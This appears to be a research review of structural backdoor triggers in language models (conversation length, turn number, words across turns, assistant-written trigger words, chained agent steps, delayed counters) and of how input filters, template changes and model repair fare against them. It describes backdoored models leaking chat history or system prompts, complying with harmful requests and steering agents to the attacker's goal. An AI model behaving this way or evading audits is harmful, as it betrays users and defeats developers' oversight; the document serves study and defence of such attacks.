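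Stretching also increases the distances between tokens without adding any tokens, so greater distances alone are enough to activate the backdoor. The model might measure these distances from the start token. Ruscio and colleagues found that later tokens in Llama and Mistral models attend heavily to the start token, even when it moves from position 0 to position 8. Nobody has tested whether a length backdoor uses it as a reference point.

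Checking how a clean model labels the same stretched articles would strengthen the case, because stretched positions are unusual inputs and a classifier might default to one label when given them. So would the reverse test, which is to squeeze the positions of a long input together and see whether the payload stops. Developers already squeeze positions so that models can handle longer texts. *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) describes position interpolation, which divides every position number by a fixed factor. With a factor of two, a 100-token input would span about 50 positions, and a backdoor with a threshold of 90 tokens should activate only at about 180. An auditor who tested the model before this change could therefore be wrong about the input length that activates the backdoor afterwards.

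The second experiment added padding, which is dummy tokens that bring an input up to a required size. The researchers put 50 dummy tokens before or after 50 real ones and used an attention mask to make the model ignore the dummies. The share of "World" labels was 26.7 percent without padding and with padding on either side, compared with 100 percent for inputs of 100 real tokens. The physical size of the input therefore doesn't activate the backdoor, and the distances have to be between tokens that the model attends to.

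The third experiment measured how well input length can be read from the model's internal state at each layer. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65, using 100 of each. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random long input above a random short one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

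In a clean model trained on the same task, conversation length was easy to read from the early layers, but the score for reading it fell to 0.90 by layer 34 as the model selected a subject for the article. In the backdoored model, the score stayed at 1.0 up to the last layer. Wen and colleagues conclude that the poisoned training caused the model to preserve the length signal through to its output.

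Part of the difference may arise because the final layers also contain the label the model is about to give. The backdoored model labels every long input "World" but only about a quarter of the short ones, so a probe that used only this label would score about 0.88. The gap between 0.88 and 1.0 suggests that the last layers hold more information about length than the label alone. The probe's task was also easy because its data included no inputs between 65 and 90 tokens, where the boundary is least clear.

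The experiments are good evidence that this Gemma model responds to distances between the tokens it attends to, but they cover one model, one threshold and one task. Qwen, Phi and Olmo also learned length triggers, but whether they use the same signal is unknown without running the same tests on them.

### Conversations that grow past the threshold

With a threshold trigger, the user can activate the backdoor just by continuing to talk. Wen and colleagues tested this in simulated chats. They trained the model to respond to the trigger with a tool call that would email the conversation history to an outside address. Tool calls, which many chat systems support, are structured outputs that other software can carry out as actions.

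| Conversation length in tokens | Trials | Tool call produced | History leaked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500–700 | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Over 700 | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The percentages correspond to 1, 17 and 24 correct leaks. With so few trials, the true rates could be quite different. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 24 to 51 percent for the middle band and about 58 to 87 percent for the longest chats. The rate still clearly increases with chat length.

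A leak counted as correct if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the start of the conversation. In a chat of 700 tokens, that is about 4 percent of the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could copy the entire history. The researchers didn't assume that a chat system would carry out the tool call, since many require the user's permission first. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

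A success rate of 75 percent is much lower than in the classification tasks, but the backdoor can activate on several replies in a long chat. If each reply after 700 tokens had an independent 75 percent chance of leaking the history correctly, at least one of two such replies would do so in about 94 percent of chats. The replies may not be independent, because a model that has just answered normally may be more likely to do so again.

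Ordinary chats reach such lengths quickly. Lu and colleagues used ninth-turn inputs with short histories, in which each turn added about 205 tokens on average. A chat growing at that rate would pass 700 tokens in its fourth turn. If the user pasted a long document into the first message, the chat would pass 700 tokens immediately.

### Why a word can crowd out length in a hybrid trigger

Wen and colleagues also built a hybrid trigger that required an input to start with the string "cf" and reach a minimum length. The training data included harmless examples that met only one condition. In the first attempt, the model still began to give the payload for inputs that had "cf" but were too short.

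The "cf" condition is much easier to learn than the length condition, because "cf" is a distinct token that is either present or absent, while length varies gradually and has no token of its own. A model that looked only for "cf" would be wrong on the short training inputs that contain it and right on nearly all the others, so only those few errors would train it to use length.

To correct these mistakes, the researchers trained the model on more harmless examples that met only one condition and came close to the length boundary. The model then behaved almost like a clean one below the threshold, even when "cf" was present, and reliably produced the payload above it. An auditor could expose a carelessly trained hybrid by trying rare strings in short messages, but exposing a carefully trained one requires the right string at the right length.

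The trigger that Lu and colleagues built by combining "cf" with a late turn had no comparable problem. One likely reason is that their attacker controlled the loss and could penalise the payload at every untriggered turn, including turns with "cf". The turn number may also be easier to learn than length, because each new turn adds a recognisable marker. The studies differ in both respects, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more.

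### How length triggers differ from turn-number triggers

A turn-number trigger depends on a count that goes up by one with each user message, however long the message is, while a length trigger depends on distances that grow with every token, whoever wrote it. The turn-number boundary is much sharper, as the comparison of eighth-turn and ninth-turn inputs showed. This may be partly because going from eight turns to nine raises the count by 12.5 percent, while going from 63 tokens to 64 raises the length by less than 2 percent. The attackers' training methods may also account for some of the difference.

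When a payload appears late in an ordinary chat, the trigger could be either the number of turns or the number of tokens. For example, a chat with twelve turns and 1,500 tokens is long enough to activate both a ninth-turn trigger and a 700-token trigger. Editing the conversation can distinguish between the two.

| Edit | Ninth turn or later | Over 700 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reword every message at the same length | Stays on | Stays on |
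| Merge neighbouring turns until six remain, keeping all the words | Switches off | Stays on |
| Cut every message to 40 percent of its length, keeping twelve turns | Stays on | Switches off |
| Rewrite the role tags and separators in an unfamiliar format | Mostly switches off | Should stay on |
| Remove the first eight turns | Switches off | Switches off if under 700 tokens remain |

Most of these outcomes follow from the definitions of the triggers. The turn-number result for rewritten tags comes from Lu and colleagues, whose backdoor succeeded in only 4.6 percent of cases when the conversation was in an unfamiliar format. The matching prediction for length is untested, and it assumes that the new format keeps the conversation about the same length and that the model can still read it properly.

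Some defences change the input's length as a side effect. ONION, a filter that deletes improbable words, can shorten the input enough to switch a length trigger off, and STRIP, a test that mixes in extra text, can lengthen it enough to switch one on. Neither changes the turn number if the text is added or deleted within existing messages.

Whether a trigger can activate also depends on how the chat system shortens old conversations. If it keeps only the latest 600 tokens, a 700-token trigger can't activate, however many turns the user takes. If it keeps the latest eight turns, a ninth-turn trigger can't activate, but the 700-token trigger still can if those eight turns are long enough.

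## Experiments with triggers spread across the conversation history

Triggers based on turn number or conversation length work with any text. Several research groups have instead built backdoors that require certain words or topics to be arranged in a particular way. The words may have to appear in separate turns, come from a specific speaker, follow a fixed order or occur a set number of times. A filter that checks only the latest message can miss such a trigger because part of it is in earlier messages.

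These triggers look like hybrids, but they count as such only if the payload also stops when the words stay and their arrangement changes.

| Condition | Content part | Structural part | Change that tests the structural part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers in different turns | The two words or topics | Which messages hold them | Put both in one message, or move one to another turn |
| A word the assistant wrote earlier | The word | Its author | Move the word into a user's message |
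| Several triggers in sequence | The triggers | Their order | Keep them all and swap two |
| A word that has occurred often enough | The word | The number of earlier occurrences | Keep the latest message and lower the count |

### Triggers in several user messages

In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models* (2024), Chen, Ivanov and colleagues put a slang word or an unusual punctuation mark into every user message of a dialogue. The payload was a predefined harmful reply to the last message. With 2 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in at least 96 percent of cases on four chatbot models.

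The researchers spread the trigger across the conversation for two reasons. Once the chatbot had a system prompt, backdoors tied to a single sentence often produced the payload without any trigger. Measured by how predictable the text is, dialogues with a small oddity in every message also looked more like clean dialogues than single sentences with a trigger word did.

A high success rate on dialogues with a trigger in every message doesn't show that the model needs all of them, because a model that reacts to just one would score the same. Ruling out that possibility requires control conversations with some of the triggers missing.

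Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used topics as triggers. In one version, the user asks harmful questions about robbery and about drugs in different turns, and the backdoored model refuses the first and answers the second. In the other, the conversation starts with harmless questions about banking and ends with a harmful one about robbery. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a normal reply on the first topic and a harmful one on the second, as judged by GPT-4.

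| Model | Topics | Clean model | Backdoored model | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Two harmful | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | Harmless, then harmful | 3% | 93% | 71% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Two harmful | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Harmless, then harmful | 8% | 86% | 69% |

Each attack success rate comes from 100 test conversations, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. When only one of the harmful topics appeared, the backdoored Vicuna refused 96 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the clean model, so its backdoor required both topics.

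Realignment means further fine-tuning on 20,000 helpful and harmless conversations, as a cautious developer might do after downloading a model. It reduced the success rate by 11 to 22 percentage points. Hao and colleagues think the reduction wasn't larger because the attacker's training data already contained similar conversations. The backdoored model handled the new data well from the start, so training had few errors to correct and changed the weights little. Realignment data from a different source weakened the backdoor in TinyLlama further, but the success rate stayed above 50 percent.

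These experiments vary which topics appear but not which turns contain them, so they do not show whether Vicuna would also give the payload if one message covered both topics. If it would, then under the replacement test the trigger would count as a two-part content trigger whose parts happened to arrive in separate turns.

### Moving the triggers to other turns

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) varied the positions of the triggers in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*. They put one short trigger in each of the first two user messages and trained the model to refuse a harmless request when both were present. The idea comes from secret sharing in cryptography, which splits a secret into parts so that anyone with too few of them learns nothing about it. Likewise, an auditor who tests one trigger at a time should learn nothing about the backdoor.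 With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an auditor who tests pairs of tokens has about 1.25 billion to try.

With 5 percent of the training data poisoned, Mistral-7B produced the payload in 99 percent of conversations that contained both of two rare tokens and in 3 percent or less of those that contained only one. An attacker would have to supply more than 5 percent of the data, because that figure excludes the extra examples, each with one token and a normal reply, that taught the model to ignore either token on its own.

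Llama-3-8B learned the rule much less well. At the same poisoning rate, it produced the payload in 75 percent of conversations with both tokens, but also in about 38 percent of those with one and 36 percent of those with neither. It needed 20 percent poisoned data to reach 99.7 percent with both tokens, and one of the tokens alone still triggered the payload 17 percent of the time.

Tong and colleagues suggest that smaller models learn such backdoors more easily, but their two models differ by only about a billion parameters. Hao and colleagues compared models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters and concluded the opposite. Each study compared only two models, which is too few to settle the question.

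Tong and colleagues tested whether position matters by swapping the two triggers, moving the second one from the second user message to the third, or using the first one twice and leaving out the second. The table gives Mistral's success rates, averaged over three poisoning rates.

| Kind of trigger | Original arrangement | Swapped | Second trigger one message later | First trigger twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
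| Rare tokens | 98% | 79% | 66% | 38% |
| People's names | 93% | 94% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Strings found by automated search | 91% | 91% | 39% | 52% |

They conclude that the backdoor doesn't depend on the position of the messages that contain the triggers. The swaps largely support this, since order made no difference for names and searched strings and only a moderate difference for rare tokens. Moving a trigger by one message had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate by between a third and more than half. In the worst single case, the rate fell from 99.7 to 12 percent. By the replacement test, this trigger is mostly content, with a structural part that affects how reliably it works.

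Tong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model forgetting earlier context, but three intervening messages are not much for a 7-billion-parameter model to handle. Another possible explanation is that the model partly learned fixed positions, since every fully triggered training example had its triggers in the first two user messages and the payload in the second reply. Training on poisoned examples with triggers at varied turns would distinguish between the two explanations.

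Repeating the first trigger almost eliminated the payload when the triggers were names, so the model needed two different names. When the triggers were searched strings, repeating the first one produced the payload about half the time, although a single occurrence had done so in less than 4 percent of cases. Some of these models had evidently learned something closer to "a strange string in two messages" than to the intended pair. The controls with one trigger could not have revealed this because they never repeated the trigger.

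### A word in the assistant's own reply

Hao and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't control what the assistant writes, so they put triggers only in the user's messages. Zhang and colleagues got around this limit by having the user ask a harmless question that the assistant would naturally answer with the trigger word. Once that word is in the conversation history, the user makes a harmful request, and the backdoored model complies instead of refusing. Neither user message contains the trigger, which helps explain why filters on the user's input had little effect.

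The payload requires a harmful request, so most ordinary users would never see it. The attack mainly helps someone who knows the word and wants to get past the model's refusals.

The main experiments used the word "dormant". It appears in about 1 in 500 exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so it would seldom turn up by accident. It is still easy to elicit, because it fits questions about volcanoes, bank accounts and biology. A rarer word would turn up by accident less often, but the user would have to ask a more suspicious question to elicit it.

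Zhang and colleagues trained the model on matched pairs of two-turn conversations. Each pair had the same first question and the same harmful request. The assistant's first replies said nearly the same thing, but only one contained the trigger word. The model learned to comply with the request when the word was present and to refuse otherwise. The first questions were broad and didn't hint at the word, so the model couldn't use them as a shortcut. The rest of the training data consisted of ordinary conversations.

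In the tests, the model wrote the first reply itself, and the word sometimes failed to appear. This allowed three control measures: how often the model refused a harmful request when the word had not appeared, how often it refused one after an ordinary first question, and how often it answered a harmless request safely after the word had appeared. The table gives the range over three poisoning rates, from 5 to 20 percent.

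| Model | Word appeared in first reply | Complied after the word | Refused when the word failed to appear | Refused after an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 57–65% | 94–99% | 89–100% | 96–98% |
| Mistral | 41–51% | 100% | 96–97% | 97–100% |
| Gemma | 22–41% | 100% | 83–94% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37–54% | 84–96% | 96–100% | 98–100% |

On the third measure, every model scored at least 97 percent. This score reflects only whether the replies were harmful, because the grader had instructions to ignore their quality. Two other trigger words, "innate" and "recessive", had success rates between 73 and 100 percent.

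Some of these figures come from small samples. The published percentages imply that, at the lowest poisoning rate, the word appeared in only 25 of Gemma's 100 test conversations with a harmful request. Gemma complied in all 25, but that result is also compatible with a true compliance rate somewhat below 90 percent.

Gemma's controls suggest that its trigger was broader than one word. In the other 75 conversations, where the word was missing, Gemma still complied with 13 harmful requests, compared with about 1 in 100 after ordinary first questions. Neither group contained the word, so the difference must come from the questions designed to elicit the word or from the replies to them. Gemma may have reacted to related words or to the subject. This pattern was much less clear in the other models.

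The success rates count only conversations in which the word appeared. At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack with the intended trigger worked in about a quarter of all Gemma's conversations. An attacker can make the word appear more often by choosing the questions. With five hand-picked questions, it appeared in all 200 trials for every model and poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as those an attacker would achieve overall. This is plausible, but the trials with hand-picked questions measured only whether the word appeared, not whether the model then complied.

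The structural part of the trigger is meant to be who wrote the word "dormant", but the experiments don't isolate this. The word appeared only in the assistant's replies in the poisoned examples, and the user never wrote it in the tests. A model that reacts to "dormant" anywhere in the history would therefore produce the same results as one that checks who wrote it. The experiments lack a test in which the user writes the word, the assistant replies without it, and the user then makes the harmful request. If the model complied, the trigger would be the word itself, regardless of who wrote it.

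The experiments also cover only two turns, with the trigger word in the reply just before the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the effect would last through several unrelated turns. The drop Tong and colleagues saw after moving a trigger by one message is a reason not to assume it would.

### How the word changes the refusal signal

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the trigger's effect inside LLaMA2. They relied on earlier research showing that a chat model's tendency to refuse corresponds to a direction in its internal state. To find this direction, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and compared the average states at the last token:

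> r = average h for harmful instructions − average h for harmless instructions
>
> refusal score = (h · r) / |r|

Here h is the internal state, written as a list of numbers, and r is the refusal direction. The score measures how far h extends along r, and a higher score means the model is more likely to refuse.

The next experiment compared 100 pairs of conversations with identical harmful requests. In each pair, the assistant's earlier reply differed by one word, which was the trigger "dormant" in one version and a neutral word such as "serene" in the other. The average score in the final layer was 71.04 with the neutral word and 67.89 with the trigger. The score was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs, too many to be plausibly due to chance.

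The change is consistent but small, at about 4 percent of the score. A shift this small could turn a refusal into compliance if the model is close to the boundary between them, but the measurement doesn't show where that boundary is. The researchers could test this by restoring the lost part of the score and checking whether the model refuses again. They could also run the same pairs through a LLaMA2 model without the backdoor, because swapping "serene" for "dormant" might move the score a little in any model.

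### Triggers in a sequence of agent steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, taking an action and reading the result before choosing the next action. The results become part of its history, so a web page can supply a trigger as easily as a user can. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such triggers persisted across later steps in agents built on a GPT model. Triggers persisted in 78 percent of attacks when they entered through the agent's memory, 60 percent when they entered through its tools, and 44 percent when they entered through its plans.

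Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, built a backdoor that needs three triggers at successive steps. Their agents shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. The first trigger was a rare token in the user's instruction, and the other two were pieces of text on pages the agent would reach by following the attacker's plan. The goal was to make the agent choose the most expensive item whatever the user had asked for. The rule at each step is

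> take malicious action k if trigger k is present now and triggers 1 to k − 1 came before it

If an expected trigger is missing, the agent abandons the plan and takes a corrective action. Each malicious action opens the page that contains the next trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to intervene after the first instruction.

The success rate at each step was between 95 and 100 percent for four text models. When one or two triggers were missing, the agents took the malicious action in at most 4 percent of cases. In a variant with a different first token and a different goal, however, the agent took the malicious action in 20 percent of cases when the first two triggers were present and the third was missing.

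These tests show that the agents needed all three triggers, but not that they needed them in order. Some tests removed triggers, but none kept all three and rearranged them. The training examples meant to teach the order also lacked an earlier trigger, so an agent that only checked whether all three pieces of text were in its history would have passed. The attack works whether or not the agent checks the order, because the store's second page opens only after the first malicious action. Exchanging the triggers on the two pages would show whether the agent's condition includes the order.

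Training with the backdoor also made some agents better at ordinary shopping tasks. AgentLM-7B, a model already trained for such tasks, originally completed 38 percent of them, compared with 56 percent after extra training on clean examples and 68 percent after training with the backdoor. A developer who compared these versions by task success would therefore have picked the one with the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training examples in which triggers were missing, which they say taught the agent to recover from unexpected pages. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which had no earlier training in the store, did better with clean examples alone.

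Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained an agent model whose hidden behaviour appears only on the first turn and only when a shell tool (a way to run commands on a computer) is available. A structural trigger therefore doesn't have to come late in a conversation.

### Triggers that build up across conversations

A backdoor could also activate only after its trigger has occurred many times. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a financial chatbot that answers questions about a certain stock normally for months, then starts recommending the stock after the ten-thousandth such question. This delay would let an attacker use a common phrase as the trigger, because the model would pass any test that involved the phrase before the count was reached.

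Their experiment was much simpler than this scenario. It used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to sort short texts into categories such as positive and negative. The triggers were pairs of rare tokens, and the backdoor made the model output a fixed category. The researchers set the backdoor to activate after 500 triggered inputs. It almost never activated earlier, apart from a few cases between 400 and 500 inputs. After 500, it succeeded in 98.7 to 100 percent of cases on four datasets.

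The model's weights did not do the counting. Ding and colleagues attached a separate module that checks each input for the trigger and adds one to a stored counter, O. The module turns the count into a value that falls as O rises:

> T(O) = a / (O + 1)^b

The backdoor activates when T(O) falls to a cutoff c, which happens after about (a/c)^(1/b) − 1 occurrences. The attacker sets the delay by choosing a, b and c. This formula would give a delay of 22 occurrences, not 500, for the constants in the paper's sensitivity test, so the measured success rates are a better guide to when the backdoor activated.

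The module also produces the behaviour both before and after the threshold. During the waiting period it hides the trigger tokens from the model, which then classifies the rest of the text as usual. After activation it adds a bonus to the attacker's category that is far larger than the scores BERT normally gives, so that category nearly always scores highest. The high success rate therefore confirms that the module works but is weak evidence of what a language model can learn.

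An ordinary chat model couldn't keep such a count by itself. Its weights don't change during use, and its input covers only the current conversation unless other software has stored information from earlier ones. A count across conversations has to be stored somewhere, such as in an added module, a memory feature that copies old notes into new chats, or a file an agent can read and write.

This storage makes the backdoor easier to find for someone with access to the model's files. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that manual inspection could reveal the module. By default, the counter also returns to zero whenever an operator reloads the model, so it might never reach the threshold in a service that restarts often.

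The replacement test needs an extra step for this kind of trigger. The rare tokens are the trigger's content component, since removing them stops the payload. The count is separate from the conversation's shape, because two identical conversations can have different outcomes if one takes place before the threshold and the other after it. A tester can check whether the outcome depends on more than the conversation by reloading the model and replaying the same conversation. If the payload appeared consistently before the reload and consistently fails to appear afterwards, the condition depends on something stored outside the conversation.

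## Tests of input filters, data filters and model repair

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for triggers made of words. Some defences delete or rewrite suspicious text in the user's message, some search the training data for poisoned examples, and others alter the trained model to try to break the link between trigger and payload. Structural triggers evade most input filters, largely because they don't depend on particular words. Model repair has had more mixed results, and whether a data filter can find the poisoned examples depends more on the payload than on the trigger.

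### Filters on the user's input

ONION assumes that the trigger is a word that doesn't fit the text around it. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Each word i gets the score

> fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. A stray "cf" makes a sentence much more surprising, so it gets a high score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a chosen limit.

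Back-translation means translating the message into another language and back, which changes words and grammar but keeps most of the meaning. It is based on the assumption that the trigger lies in the exact wording.

RAP assumes that a trigger makes the output hard to change. It adds a specially trained rare word to the input and measures how far the probability of the attacker's output falls. A small fall suggests that the input contains a trigger.

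The table gives the range of attack success rates across the models and settings in each study.

| Filter | Turn number | Length | Word in the assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0–99.4% | 100% | 83.8–100% |
| ONION | 95.5–99.8% | 90.5–98.9% | 84.2–100% |
| Back-translation | 94.8–99.6% | Not tested | 71.0–100% |
| RAP | Not tested | Not tested | 81.6–100% |

Neither filter changes the number of turns in a conversation, and Lu and colleagues found that neither changed the turn-number trigger's success rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points on any model. The rate rose slightly in half of the eight tests, so the differences are probably noise.

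ONION had some effect on the length trigger. Wen and colleagues ran it at three levels of strictness on inputs that averaged 100 tokens. The mildest setting left an average of 98.4 tokens and an attack success rate of 98.9 percent, while the strictest left 89.9 tokens and a rate of 90.5 percent. ONION shortened some inputs below the length threshold, but it didn't detect the trigger, which contains no odd word to find. If a quarter of the inputs would have received the attacker's label anyway, the strictest setting kept the backdoor from activating on about 13 percent of all inputs.

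This effect depends on inputs being close to the threshold. A 200-token input that loses a tenth of its tokens is still far above a threshold of 90. Deleting a tenth of the text in harmless messages would also make the answers somewhat worse.

The answer-side attack avoids these filters because its trigger word appears only in the assistant's earlier reply. Zhang and colleagues report that the defences reduced attack success only minimally, which is true in most settings. However, back-translation reduced the success rate from 95.8 to 74.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1 at the middle poisoning rate, and from 93.8 to 75.8 percent for LLaMA2 at the lowest. The DeepSeek-R1 rates correspond to about 46 of 48 conversations without the filter and 29 of 39 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone.

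Rewriting the harmful request may have made it less like the requests in the poisoned training data, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause. An operator could also back-translate the assistant's stored replies, which contain the trigger word. This might change "dormant" to "inactive" in some conversations. ONION would probably be less useful there, because the attacker chose a word that fits its context.

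### When STRIP creates the trigger

STRIP, like RAP, assumes that a triggered input keeps producing the same output when the text around the trigger changes. It mixes the input with random clean texts and measures the entropy of the first token the model generates. Entropy is close to zero when the model almost always gives the same answer, so STRIP treats low entropy as a warning that the input may contain a trigger.

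Wen and colleagues tested STRIP on a Gemma model with a 90-token threshold. For each length range, they made 15 altered copies of each of 50 inputs. The added text was about 60 tokens long, which gives the approximate lengths in the second column.

| Input length | Length with added text | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
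| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

For the shortest inputs, the backdoored model looked no more suspicious than the clean one. The two differed only when the added text took the copies well past 90 tokens. In the second row, the average copy was over the threshold, but the entropy had fallen only a little. Some of the added texts were probably shorter than average, and the trigger's boundary is also gradual.

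The original inputs in this test were all too short to activate the backdoor, but STRIP activated it by adding text to them. As a filter on individual messages, STRIP would therefore have raised false alarms about harmless inputs of 50 or 60 tokens, although those alarms would have been evidence that the model had a backdoor.

The result is also of limited help to the attacker, because STRIP should flag the inputs that activate a threshold trigger. Those inputs already exceed the threshold and stay above it when STRIP adds text. STRIP fails when an auditor uses only short test inputs. It should also do badly against exact and band triggers, as Wen and colleagues point out, because the added text can push an input out of the range that activates them.

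Lu and colleagues didn't test STRIP against the turn-number trigger, but the same reasoning suggests that it could work. Adding text to the ninth user message doesn't change the turn number, so a model that always answers with the same sentence at that turn would have an entropy near zero. The operator would have to run the test that late in the conversation. The payload that shortens answers would be much harder to detect with STRIP, since those answers vary with the question.

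### Changing the chat template

Lu and colleagues also tried two defences aimed at structure. Both assume that the model recognises the turn number from the chat template's markers.

Template perturbation, the milder method, replaces each model's own role tags with the plain labels "User:" and "Response:" and leaves the rest of the template unchanged. The backdoor's success rate fell from 96.0 to 86.2 percent for LLaMA and stayed at about 98 percent or above for the other three models. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on one particular tag.

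The stronger defense, template serialization, rewrites the conversation in a format that the model doesn't normally use, with different tags, separators and message boundaries. The words and their order stay the same. The backdoor's reported success rates were 39.14 percent for LLaMA, 39.21 for Qwen, 39.82 for Mistral and 46.32 for DeepSeek. These figures understate the defense's effect because they include the 40 percent of samples that the researchers left in the normal template. On the 60 percent they rewrote, the average success rate was 4.6 percent.

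If the untouched samples had the usual average success rate of 98.10 percent, the overall rate should be

> 0.4 × 98.10% + 0.6 × 4.6% = 39.24% + 2.76% = 42.0%

The four reported rates average 41.1 percent, which is close enough. Nearly all the remaining success came from conversations that the defence hadn't touched.

The same calculation for each model suggests that the defence was less effective on DeepSeek than on the others. For LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral, the untouched samples account for almost the whole success rate. For DeepSeek, they account for only about 39.8 of the 46.3 points, which implies a success rate of roughly 11 percent on rewritten conversations. DeepSeek may sometimes have been able to follow the turns in the unfamiliar format.

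Rewriting every conversation brought the success rate below 5 percent, but it also reduced the backdoored models' scores on the MMLU exam by 45.9 percent. This must be a relative loss, because the four models averaged about 0.59 before the defence, and losing 45.9 percentage points would have left them at about 0.14, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A relative loss leaves them at about 0.32, not far above guessing. Clean models lost 47.4 percent, so the damage comes from the format rather than the backdoor.

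Rewriting only 60 percent of samples did less damage, but it still lowered LLaMA's score from 0.461 to 0.328 and DeepSeek's from 0.574 to 0.344.

A model that can barely answer exam questions in the new format may also be failing to follow the conversation, so it's unclear how much of the backdoor's disappearance is due to the missing markers and how much to general confusion. Training the model to use the new format would probably restore its accuracy and help separate the two explanations, but it might also restore the backdoor if the model learned to count turns from the new markers.

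### Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

None of the standard ways of repairing a model requires the trigger to be a word, but whether they work depends on how the model stores the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data works if the new training overwrites the link between trigger and payload. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little to ordinary answers, which works if the backdoor depends on those weights. Quantization stores the weights with less numerical precision, which helps only if the backdoor depends on small differences between them.

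Lu and colleagues applied all three to the turn-number backdoor, although their pruning method supported only LLaMA.

| Model | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 96.04% | 96.28% | 52.37% | 97.89% |
| Qwen | 98.64% | 95.32% | – | 89.21% |
| Mistral | 98.29% | 70.64% | – | 98.57% |
| DeepSeek | 99.43% | 97.00% | – | 87.21% |

Pruning had the largest effect, but it reduced LLaMA's MMLU score from 0.461 to 0.350. A success rate of 52 percent is still high for a trigger that stays on once the conversation reaches it. If each late reply were independent, the payload would appear at least once in about 89 percent of conversations that continued to the eleventh turn.

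Fine-tuning substantially weakened the backdoor only in Mistral. The backdoor may have persisted in LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek because the fine-tuning was too weak rather than because the backdoor is hard to remove. The MMLU scores of these three models were identical to three decimal places before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that the clean training changed them very little. Mistral's score fell from 0.616 to 0.613. Longer or stronger training might have substantially weakened the backdoor in more of the models.

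Quantization had little effect on the attack's success rate for LLaMA and Mistral but reduced it by 9 to 12 points for Qwen and DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split for the answer-side attack when they reduced their models to 4-bit precision. Its success rate fell to between 74 and 84 percent for DeepSeek-R1 but stayed at 88 percent or higher for the other models. These results suggest that a structural backdoor would usually survive quantization, which many people use to run open-weight models with less memory.

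Wen and colleagues tested whether a length backdoor survives fine-tuning on an unrelated task. While training a model on coding tasks, they implanted the backdoor that leaks the system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to classify news. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40 percent. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55 percent, compared with 91.68 percent for a model that had started out clean, so the accuracy would have given the developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

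This experiment shows what happens when a developer isn't trying to remove a backdoor. A developer who is trying to remove one has an advantage if the trigger is structural. Training a model to stop responding to a secret phrase requires examples that contain the phrase. But any conversation with nine or more turns contains the ninth-turn trigger, and any long input contains the length trigger, so ordinary long conversations with good replies would directly contradict the backdoor, while no number of short ones would. The success rates after fine-tuning are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the clean examples met the trigger condition. A useful experiment would fine-tune two copies of the same backdoored model on equal amounts of clean text, one on short conversations and the other on long ones.

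Larger amounts of later training don't guarantee the removal of a backdoor, at least for content triggers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted through the web text used for a model's initial training. They survived fine-tuning on clean data, training on pairs of better and worse replies (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

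*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) tested safety training on counselling chatbots. A phrase expressing distress made these chatbots steer the user towards treatment that a third party wanted to promote. The version of the attack that changes one reply succeeded 84 percent of the time without a defence, 85 percent after DPO and 51 percent after reinforcement learning with a safety score. Llama Guard, a model that blocks unsafe replies, reduced the rate to 57 percent. Such an output filter doesn't rely on assumptions about the trigger, so it would still work if the trigger were structural, but it can stop only payloads that it recognises as unsafe.

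### Removal methods that don't need the trigger

Some newer methods aim to remove backdoors more reliably. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents one that assumes the defender already knows the trigger. The paper defines a trigger as a set of strings with a rule for inserting them into a prompt. A turn number isn't a string, but a defender who suspected a turn-number trigger could use an insertion rule that puts eight earlier turns before any prompt.

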